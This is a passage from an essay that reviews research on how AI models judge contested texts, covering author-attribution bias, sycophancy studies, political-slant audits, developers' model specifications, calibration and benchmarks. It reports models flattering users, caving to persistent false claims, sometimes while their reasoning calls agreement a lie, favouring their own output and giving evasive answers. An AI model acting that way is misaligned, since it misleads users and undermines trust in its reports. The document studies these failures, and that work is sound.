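Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement, often falsely, to a source such as "a person", "a person from China" or another AI model.

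When the prompt named no author, the models' average agreement was above 90 percent. It fell for all four models when the prompt gave the author as "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and fewer than 3 for o3-mini.

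Germani and Spitale think the models were rating each statement from the viewpoint expected of its author, as the models' explanations suggest. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to a Chinese person, on the grounds that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. Grok 2 cut its rating of a statement supporting public health care from 95 percent to 0 when the statement was attributed to an American.

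An assistant that judged a book by its author's politics would be unfair to a free-market economist who had come to oppose water privatisation. It might mark her down for arguing out of character, although reaching a conclusion that goes against her politics suggests, if anything, that evidence can change her mind.

These effects may not be the same size for books. The models rated how much they agreed with each statement, not how reliable it was, and the labels covered nationality and AI authorship but not politics. The statements were also easy to agree with, because the prompt had asked each model for "the right position to hold". Models would probably disagree more about a polemic, even with no author named.

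Names still affect the scores newer models give. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents, changing only the filename given in the prompt. Filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT" typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but the gap between two filenames reached 0.85 on one document. Averaging across documents hid some of the bias. Gemini scored an economics answer 0.24 points higher under the name Chen than under Sergey and a book extract 0.35 points lower, so the average difference across all four documents was only 0.05.

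### When an author's record is evidence

An author's past can be a good reason for suspicion. A reader of another David Irving book about Hitler has reason to check the notes first, because a court found that he distorted documents on that subject. Irving's links with neo-Nazis helped the judge decide whether the distortions were deliberate, but only the documents could show that he had distorted anything.

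People who dismissed the critics of *Arming America* as a gun-lobby backlash judged them by their politics instead of checking their claims. The critics turned out to be right about the book's gun counts.

A record of bad notes is relevant because it concerns the same work the assistant has to judge. An author's political party is much weaker evidence. It suggests which way any errors would lean, and so where to look for them, but not that she made any. Money from a rival water company would likewise be a reason to check carefully what she left out.

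Even a bad record matters much less once the assistant has checked the claim. Suppose 25 percent of the notes in one author's earlier books were bad, and 10 percent in another's. The assistant compares a new note by each author with its source, using a check that catches 95 percent of bad notes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones. If both notes pass, the chance that each is still bad is:

First author: (0.25 × 0.05) ÷ (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 1.7 percent

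Second author: (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6 percent

The gap between the authors has shrunk from 15 points to about 1. An author's record should therefore count most for claims the assistant can't check, such as those from an anonymous interview. If two passages pass the same checks, calling one of them dubious because of its author's politics is prejudice.

### What the user says about the book

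Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They then repeated the requests, adding a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The feedback became more positive when the user said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it.

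Training probably contributed, because developers train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such pairs and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Those five assistants are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7 percent of the time on average when the users made simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X".

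Some newer models agree less when a user openly asks for agreement, but other wording still makes them agree more. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. GPT-6.1 Sol was 28 points less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than to answer yes to the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Agreement also rose by about 27 points when the user sounded hesitant rather than confident, ending with "maybe?" instead of "right?"

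Naming a cat is a matter of taste, so a model that agreed made no factual error. Still, the results suggest that an assistant could answer "This book is propaganda, right?" carefully but go along with "I've decided this book is propaganda. Is it reliable?"

Sycophancy can also make an answer vague. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how models judged people's opinions independently with how they replied to the people who held those opinions. When replying, the models shifted towards agreeing or taking no stance. A user who loved *Sold Downstream* might hear that it "raises important questions" when she needed to hear that its main figure was in doubt.

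### When the user keeps arguing

A user who dislikes a verdict may argue with it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user never conceded and made a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions on which each tested model asserted the false belief or never stated the correct position to begin with.

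| Model | Wrong in first reply | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, so its score warrants extra caution. A person who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 88.

Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position still there in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning but agreed anyway in its reply. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with models weakening their positions.

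Sycophancy sometimes falls over more turns. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models on questions about images, and sycophancy in Grok 4.2's reasoning fell from 37 percent under a single challenge to 11 percent over several turns. Only one other model improved.

Few real users will argue for 25 turns. The simulated user was also always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. Never changing its answer would be a fault in an assistant judging a book. If the woman reading *Sold Downstream* sends a photograph of an endnote showing that the 41 percent includes sewerage charges, the assistant should revise its answer. It should revise for a new source, a better calculation or a flaw in its own reasoning, but not because she has repeated herself or become annoyed.

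An assistant can be kind to a user without agreeing with everything they believe. *FIGS* (2026) points out that early sycophancy studies did not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. For example, an assistant can agree that a large water bill is a good reason to be angry without agreeing that bills rose by 41 percent.

### Political slant and how to measure it

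Models may also have their own political slant. Researchers usually look for one by giving a model a political questionnaire and placing its answers on a left-right scale. Most such studies put the leading models on the left.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) got the same result with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of 500 survey questions that strongly divide American voters. That range fell to 14 to 43 percent when the researchers added a sentence identifying the person asking as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 percent when the person was identified as a progressive Democrat instead.

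Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the questionnaires partly measure sycophancy towards the inferred asker. In 75 percent of cases where nobody had been identified, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer as the one the person wanted to hear. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative answer, and the researchers accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. They also regard the left lean under the usual prompt as real, but doubt that it shows a fixed ideology.

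Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that questionnaires force assistants to choose a side when they would often decline to give an opinion. They instead ran five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants on 38 topics, using simulated users who supported a claim, opposed it or were undecided. They counted an assistant as holding a position if it took the same side with all three users, and as sycophantic if it sided with whichever user it was talking to. The median rate of sycophancy was 50 percent when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79 percent when they argued their case without asking.

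Models can agree because they share a slant, and all six in the questionnaire study leaned the same way. So the strong agreement among Germani and Spitale's four models may not be evidence against deeply entrenched political agendas, although they interpret it that way.

None of this shows that an assistant would call a true figure false because a conservative had published it. Slant is more likely to affect judgements of framing and theory, such as which omissions count as serious and which rival explanations deserve a mention. The slant could also change direction depending on the user. An assistant that leans left by default might be too easy on a right-wing book once a user has said she is a Republican.

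### When the book criticises the assistant's maker

Anyone who asks ChatGPT about Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is asking an OpenAI product to judge a critical history of OpenAI. The answer could protect the company without containing any false statements, for example by opening with the water comparison that Hao had to correct by a factor of 1,000 and barely mentioning what she reports about OpenAI. Training a model to avoid any appearance of favouritism could make it too generous to the book. Assistants from Google and Anthropic have conflicts of interest too, because the book criticises their industry as well as one of their main competitors.

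OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes among its goals protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". This is more naturally read as a goal of keeping the models from causing scandals than as a reason for ChatGPT to play down Hao's criticisms, even though a critical book can harm a company's reputation. An assistant that users caught shielding OpenAI would itself cause a scandal. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that its goals can conflict and that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it, so we can't tell from the wording alone how ChatGPT treats the book.

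Studies of how models judge their own work offer indirect evidence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models' apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers allowed for its quality and for how strict each judge was. But most often, a model scored work higher when it was labelled as its own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. When Popov tested unlabelled AI-written texts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favoured those from their own model families, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's down. Favouring one's own writing is different from defending one's maker, so these results can't predict what ChatGPT would tell a user about Hao.

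An assistant in this position should disclose the conflict in a sentence, such as "OpenAI made me, and this book criticises OpenAI." That warns the user but doesn't correct a biased answer. Evidence she can check protects her better. Anyone can repeat the division that exposed the water error, whoever built the assistant. Claims about private conversations inside OpenAI are harder to check, because outsiders may have no documents to consult. For those, the user should compare the answer with those of another company's assistant and a knowledgeable human reviewer.

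### Why telling a model to be fair is not enough

Telling an assistant to ignore who wrote the book and who is asking may not keep either from influencing its verdict. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, using 60 disputes such as flatmates arguing over cleaning. The models always saw both sides' accounts in full, and only the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side" changed. Both models favoured the user on average, even when told to ignore which side was the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

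It worked better to have a fresh copy of the model judge the dispute with neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and then show that verdict to the model that knew which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 79 percent of the time. It followed 83 percent of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76 percent of those that didn't, so some bias remained. Both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

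To judge a book this way, an assistant can give a fresh copy of itself the passage, the endnote and the cited source, but not the author's name, the title, the filename or anything the user has said about the book. Users can do something similar by pasting the passage into a new chat with memory turned off. A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, recommends asking with and without saying where the text came from, and treating any change in the answer as a warning. It also suggests asking for separate scores for evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, to keep the model's attention on the text.

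Blind judging has limits. A model may recognise a famous book such as Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, and a polemic's politics are usually clear within a paragraph. Hiding the author's name also hides the author's record of accuracy, so the assistant should consider that record after judging the text, for the claims it could not check.

Mirrored judging helps with the politics that remain in the text. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models on the same international conflict with the countries swapped, and counts it as unequal treatment if a model refuses to answer for only one of them. AI developers use similar pairs to test their models for even-handedness. For *Sold Downstream*, the assistant could imagine a book in favour of privatisation that credits private owners with a 41 percent fall in leaks but doesn't mention that leaks fell 39 percent at the publicly owned company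 next door. If it would call that omission misleading, it should say the same about the missing comparison of bills in *Sold Downstream*.

An assistant should judge the two books by the same standard, even if it reaches different verdicts. If 2 of 40 notes fail in one book and 15 of 40 fail in the other, calling the books equally reliable would be false balance.

The assistant should also settle its findings before it considers the user's opinion. Because that opinion often arrives in the first message, a separate copy of the assistant may have to do the checking, using a neutral version of the question. For the 41 percent figure, that copy would record what the price lists and household bills show and whether each includes sewerage. The assistant can then use the woman's message to decide which findings she needs, such as the figure for her letter. It should correct its reply if the reply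 is kinder or harsher to the book than the findings support.

Spitale told the University of Zurich that models are safest as "useful assistants, but never judges". Showing the woman the findings partly addresses his concern, because she can use them to reach her own verdict.

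## How firmly to answer and how to word the verdict

If Spitale is right that models should never be judges, an assistant should give the woman reading *Sold Downstream* the price lists and household bills and let her judge the book herself. But she asked whether the book is reliable, and she may have only ten minutes before she posts her letter. The assistant therefore has to decide whether to give a verdict before deciding how to word it. Its developer has usually tried to settle part of that question in advance.

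### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* asks for calibrated answers, even where these conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty, and calls them "epistemic cowardice". An example would be an assistant that knew a figure was wrong but replied that opinions differ.

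In the same document, Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and to be wary of promoting its own views. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

These demands conflict less than they seem to. Askell and colleagues write that Claude can still say that some things are false, and they ask it to present several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". An assistant should therefore present several views on whether anyone should profit from water, but if a book misstates the size of a water bill in 2016, the assistant can say so.

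Under Anthropic's constitution, which was still on the company's website at the end of November 2026, Claude should also never create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. In a verdict on a book, an assistant can break this rule while criticising the author for the same fault, for example by opening with the one bad number in a book whose other notes are sound.

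OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, and to approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear. That rule applies when a user says she has decided a book is propaganda and then asks whether it is reliable.

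The new wording looks stricter than the 2025 version, where OpenAI used a neutral political stance as an example of a guideline. Guidelines were the weakest kind of default, and hints in a conversation could override them. Newsroom America, however, describes the objective approach as a default that OpenAI has kept.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and quotes a new passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out a consequence that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. For *Sold Downstream*, this means an assistant can warn the woman that a figure might embarrass her, but she decides what goes in the letter. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and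 practice. A polemic with sound figures and a weak theory is a difficult case, and his main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about such cases.

OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about instructions, but the same worry applies to a model that tells everyone who asks whether private water companies are immoral.

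Neither company claims that its models always behave as it intends. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI repeated this caveat for the new Spec. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude switch off balanced perspectives, such as in a debate-practice app. A user of such an app could get a one-sided verdict from a model that would be even-handed elsewhere.

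### The case for holding back

An assistant's verdict reaches far more people than a friend's. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending Claude the same message, because Claude's way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice. They use this exercise mainly for potentially dangerous requests, but it also works for verdicts on books.

Suppose that 1,000 readers each ask a different well-read friend about the same book, and that each friend has an 80 percent chance of judging it correctly. If the friends' mistakes are unrelated, the number of readers who get a correct answer will usually fall between 775 and 825:

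1,000 × 0.8 ± 1.96 × √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 800 ± 25

Suppose instead that all 1,000 readers ask one assistant, which judges 80 percent of books correctly and gives everyone the same answer. Its average accuracy is no worse than the friends', but on one book in five every reader gets the same wrong verdict, so none of them can correct the others. Real assistants' answers vary with the wording of the question, so the difference is smaller in practice.

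Models can also change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so an assistant assessing a book would probably change fewer minds. Still, a verdict full of confident figures resembles the most persuasive answers in the study, and readers will not check most of the figures.

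Relying on an assistant may also weaken people's own checking. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images. They were 21 percent more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by about 15 percent, according to an early version of the researchers' paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025).

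That drop is worrying, but the study was small, and boredom after a month of headlines could have contributed. Judging a headline is also much quicker than judging a book. Someone who would never have opened an archive loses little by letting an assistant do it.

Askell and colleagues consider some dependence healthy. People rely on doctors and encyclopedias without checking what they are told, and this is healthy as long as they have good reason to think the source is reliable and would stop relying on it if it became unreliable. An assistant can support that kind of trust by showing which page it read and how it arrived at any number it gives. A user who checks two or three of these and finds a mistake will know to rely on the assistant less.

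### The case for answering

A reader who gets no verdict still has to decide whether to include the figure in her letter. She will either keep it or cut it because a hostile column scared her off, and in both cases she will know less than the assistant did. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

Vague answers can also mislead. If the price lists settle a figure and the assistant says "some critics have questioned it", the reader will reasonably conclude that the question is open. This is false balance even though the sentence is true, and it favours whichever side has the worse evidence.

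An assistant's power to persuade can do good when its facts are right. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with more than 2,000 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant that only listed both sides probably would not have achieved this.

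People also seldom ask for voting advice, the kind of judgement that critics of AI verdicts fear most. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, or roughly one political conversation in 575. People more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Judging a book is different from giving voting advice, and these figures cover only one company's users, but they suggest that an assistant could keep quiet about its values and disappoint very few people.

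The worries about scale and persuasion are strongest for values and broad theories, where a model could push millions of people towards one side of a dispute that evidence can't settle. Evasion does the most harm on questions of fact, because the assistant may already have the answer. An assistant should therefore give a verdict, but be much firmer about facts than about values and broad theories.

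### How firm to be about each layer

Suppose the assistant has now found sewerage charges in the price lists, and both figures for *Sold Downstream* are right. Bills rose by 41 percent with sewerage and 14 percent without it. The table shows how the assistant might word its findings.

| Layer | How to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented fact | Firmly, once checked | "Bills rose by 41 percent including sewerage, and by 14 percent for water alone." |
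| Framing | By naming what is missing and why it matters | "The book leaves out the city next door, where a public company raised bills by 39 percent. That makes private ownership look more important than it may be." |
| Interpretive theory | By comparison with its rivals | "The cost of replacing old pipes could explain the rise in both cities. Private ownership could explain only one of them." |
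| Values | By setting out the choice and leaving it to the user | "You could still think it wrong for anyone to profit from water. The bills can't settle that." |

An assistant can be firm only about facts it has checked. For the rest, "I couldn't confirm this" is clearer than "This may be somewhat uncertain," which could mean that the assistant found conflicting evidence or that it never looked.

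When an assistant judges a book's framing, the explanation matters more than the label. A user who hears only that a book is "biased" can't use that information, and she may think the figures are wrong. If she hears that the author left out the neighbouring city, she can decide whether the omission matters for her purposes.

Comparative verdicts suit theories about society because hardly any of these theories is simply proved or refuted. If a parent asks about Haidt's account of phones and teenagers, it is more useful to say that trials support some benefit from cutting down but don't show what caused the rise in distress. Calling the account "controversial" gives the parent almost no information.

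An assistant that is reticent about values should still be willing to discuss them. It can give the best cases for and against public ownership. It can also argue as a campaigner would if a user asks it to. Askell and colleagues call this a performative assertion, meaning that speaker and listener both know the words do not express the speaker's own view, and they don't count it as lying.

Reticence is appropriate only for questions on which reasonable people still disagree. An assistant asked about David Irving's books on Hitler can say that a court found Irving deliberately falsified history, and that his denial of the Holocaust is false. It doesn't need to present Holocaust denial as one of two perspectives.

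The overall verdict should state what the book is good for. "It's a good source for the history of the sale, but not for the claim that public ownership would have kept bills down" is more useful than an averaged rating such as "moderately reliable".

### Summaries that claim more than the evidence

A verdict summarises findings, and summaries tend to overstate the findings they are based on. In a calibrated summary, each sentence is no broader and no more certain than the evidence behind it.

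Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for small changes of wording that widen a claim, such as changing "the treatment was effective in these patients" to "the treatment is effective", or turning a result into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Models overgeneralised more when they were asked to be accurate.

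In a comparison with summaries written by people, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high. Readers can easily take this to mean that models overgeneralised nearly five times as often, but odds work differently from percentages. If 20 percent of the human summaries had contained one, an invented figure, the models' rate would have been about 55 percent:

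0.20 ÷ 0.80 × 4.85 ≈ 1.21

1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.55

That is less than three times the human rate. Describing it as "five times as often" would itself be an overgeneralised summary.

Newer models have replaced all ten, so the rates could be quite different now. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their sample tended to do worse than the older ones, so models that improve in other areas may not improve in this one. In the *LongNovel* tests, some more recent models still had trouble recognising other people's faulty summaries of fiction, a related but different skill.

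People make the same mistake, as Haidt and Rausch did with the expert panel's statement on sleep.

When an assistant judges a polemic, its claim can widen several times between the finding and the verdict. Suppose that 4 of the 40 notes it checked in *Sold Downstream* didn't support their sentences. "A tenth of the notes are wrong" applies the sample's rate to the whole book and leaves out the range of 4 to 23 percent. "The notes are unreliable" also leaves out the number. "The book is unreliable" covers interviews and arguments that the assistant never checked. A reader who sees only that last sentence can't tell that it is based on four notes.

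Before sending its answer, an assistant can match each sentence to a finding. It should restore any missing limits on the finding, such as the place, the years or the number of notes checked, and delete any sentence that no finding supports.

A summary can also claim too little. "There are some questions about the water figures" would badly understate a 1,000-fold error.

### Making confident words match accuracy

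An assistant can repeat a finding exactly and still sound too sure of it. If too many of the figures it calls "almost certainly correct" are wrong, it should check more carefully or say "probably". Researchers grade stated probabilities with measures such as the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

Models can estimate, to some extent, how likely they are to be wrong. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the confidence that models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in their answers with the probabilities the models computed internally for those answers. The stated confidence was usually the better guide to accuracy, often with about half the calibration error. But the questions had short factual answers, and stated confidence may be much less reliable when a model judges a whole chapter.

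Users may miss an assistant's doubt even when it is well founded. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assistant should avoid padding an uncertain verdict with background on the author, because the extra length alone could make the verdict more convincing.

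Band, Li and colleagues (2024) went further in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* and trained a model to write text that helps readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. This is a good standard for a verdict on a book too. After reading the verdict, a user should be able to estimate roughly how often the author's other figures are correct.

Confidence also shrinks when a conclusion depends on several claims. Suppose that the case against private ownership in *Sold Downstream* needs three things to be true: the company cut repairs, it did so to pay dividends, and the cuts later raised bills. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about even:

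0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

An assistant that called each claim in an argument "likely" and then called the whole argument "likely" would overstate the probability that the argument holds. Claims in real arguments are often related, which can make that probability higher or lower than if they were independent, but the assistant should still judge the conclusion separately from its parts.

### What readers understand by "likely"

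Even a calibrated assistant can mislead a reader who understands its words differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled that he and his colleagues agreed in 1951 to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

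Readers can misunderstand a probability word even when its definition is published. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they took sentences with these terms to express. Their answers were generally closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the word.

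An assistant should follow that example when it has actual figures. "Very likely wrong" is weaker than "wrong in both documents I checked", and "most of the notes hold up" is weaker than "36 of the 40 notes I checked hold up". It shouldn't invent a percentage when it has nothing to count. Calling Hao's empire theory "65 percent correct" would look precise, but nobody could say what the other 35 percent consisted of.

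The climate panel also separates how probable something is from how good the evidence is. This distinction is useful for judging books, because "it could go either way" can mean that the assistant found strong evidence on both sides of a claim or that it found none. If it found none, a single document could settle the matter, and the user might already have it.

An assistant should take particular care with "could" and "can", because almost any claim worded that way is true. If it repeats Hao's "could use", it should add that the claim holds when the data centre runs at its maximum flow.

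### Three answers about *Empire of AI*

Suppose a man halfway through Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* tells an assistant that a friend says the water claims were debunked, and asks whether he can still trust the book. An evasive answer might be:

> Many readers consider *Empire of AI* an important investigation of the AI industry, while others have questioned some of its claims about water use. With any book on a controversial subject, it's best to consult several sources and form your own view.

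Every sentence in this answer is true, but the man learns nothing from it because he already knew that someone had questioned the water claims. The answer treats the error as a matter of opinion, although Hao has acknowledged it. The last sentence sounds respectful of his judgement but doesn't give him the information he needs to judge the claims.

A sweeping answer has the opposite fault:

> No. The book's main claim about water was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and the author had to admit it. This shows that her comparison of AI companies with empires is activism, not journalism, so everything else in the book deserves scepticism.

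This tells him about the error, but it turns one comparison in one chapter into the book's "main claim" about water, and "forced to admit it" makes a published correction sound like a confession. It also dismisses a theory over a wrong unit, even though the theory also rests on claims about labour and power. "Yes, she has fixed it, so you can trust the book" would be just as sweeping, because a correction to one chapter is no evidence that the others are accurate.

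A layered answer could be only a little longer:

> I wouldn't rely on the first edition's water figures, but they aren't a reason to write off the whole book. Your friend is right about the most striking one. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use over 1,000 times as much water as the local residents. It would use slightly more than they do, and only if it ran at its maximum all year. She has published a correction. The error weakens her chapter on data centres, but her comparison of AI companies with empires also depends on how the companies treat workers and use other people's writing, and I haven't checked those parts. Whether "empire" is a fair word depends partly on what you think of the power these companies have. I'd trust the book more if documents confirmed her reporting on OpenAI, and less if that reporting contained errors as serious as this one. Which edition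 do you have?

The first sentence gives the verdict, so he could stop there and still know what to do. The assistant is firm about the number, which anyone can check by division. It states the condition that Hao's wording leaves out and treats the problem as limited to the chapter that relied on the figure. It explains what else matters about the theory, admits what it hasn't checked, and leaves the moral judgement about the word "empire" to him. It also tells him what evidence would change the verdict, so he can watch for it in the second half of the book.

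The answer concentrates on water because the user asked about water. It would give a distorted picture to someone who asked only whether the book was worth reading, because most of it is about one mistake. ChatGPT would also need to add that it was made by OpenAI, which the book criticises.

If the man replies that he has the corrected edition, the assistant should withdraw its warning about the factor of 1,000. It should keep the point about the maximum flow, because Hao's correction did not add that condition.

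## Testing whether assistants do this well

It is hard to know how often an assistant would judge a book well when nobody has checked it, as other people have already done for the water error in *Empire of AI*. Measuring this would take a benchmark, a standard test that researchers can run on any model, and nobody appears to have published one for verdicts on polemical books.

The closest test that uses books, *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), had models summarise 50 books from memory and used models to mark the results. Some summaries described a film or television version instead of the book. One summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* gave a central role to time travel, which isn't in the novel. An assistant could similarly confuse a polemic with its reviews. But a perfect score would show only that a model knew what was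 in a book, because a model can summarise a false claim accurately without recognising that it is false.

Tests of news and political answers come closer, though each leaves out something that a verdict on a book needs.

### Opinion and fact in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. One criterion was whether an answer clearly distinguished fact from opinion.

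They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems, at 20 percent. Only 6 percent of the answers had a significant problem with separating opinion from fact, but including minor problems raises that to about 24 percent. In one case, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim it had taken from an interview with a Czech politician. An assistant that did this with a polemic would present the author's opinions as findings.

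The 6 percent could easily be too low for books, because questions such as "Who is the Pope?" give an assistant few opinions to mishandle. Apart from sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which is much more like asking whether a polemic is reliable.

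The rate for opinion and fact also ranged from 1 to 17 percent across broadcasters. Each broadcaster's journalists rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, all in response to their own broadcaster's prompts. The EBU and BBC accept that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain some of the variation. A test of book verdicts should therefore have people from different backgrounds rate the same answers.

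The study also didn't test whether assistants can judge an author's selection of evidence or compare a theory with its rivals, which are two of the layers in a polemic. Journalists did rate whether answers gave enough context, which is close to framing.

### The developers' own tests

AI companies mostly test for political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers by comparing their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced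 all of these.

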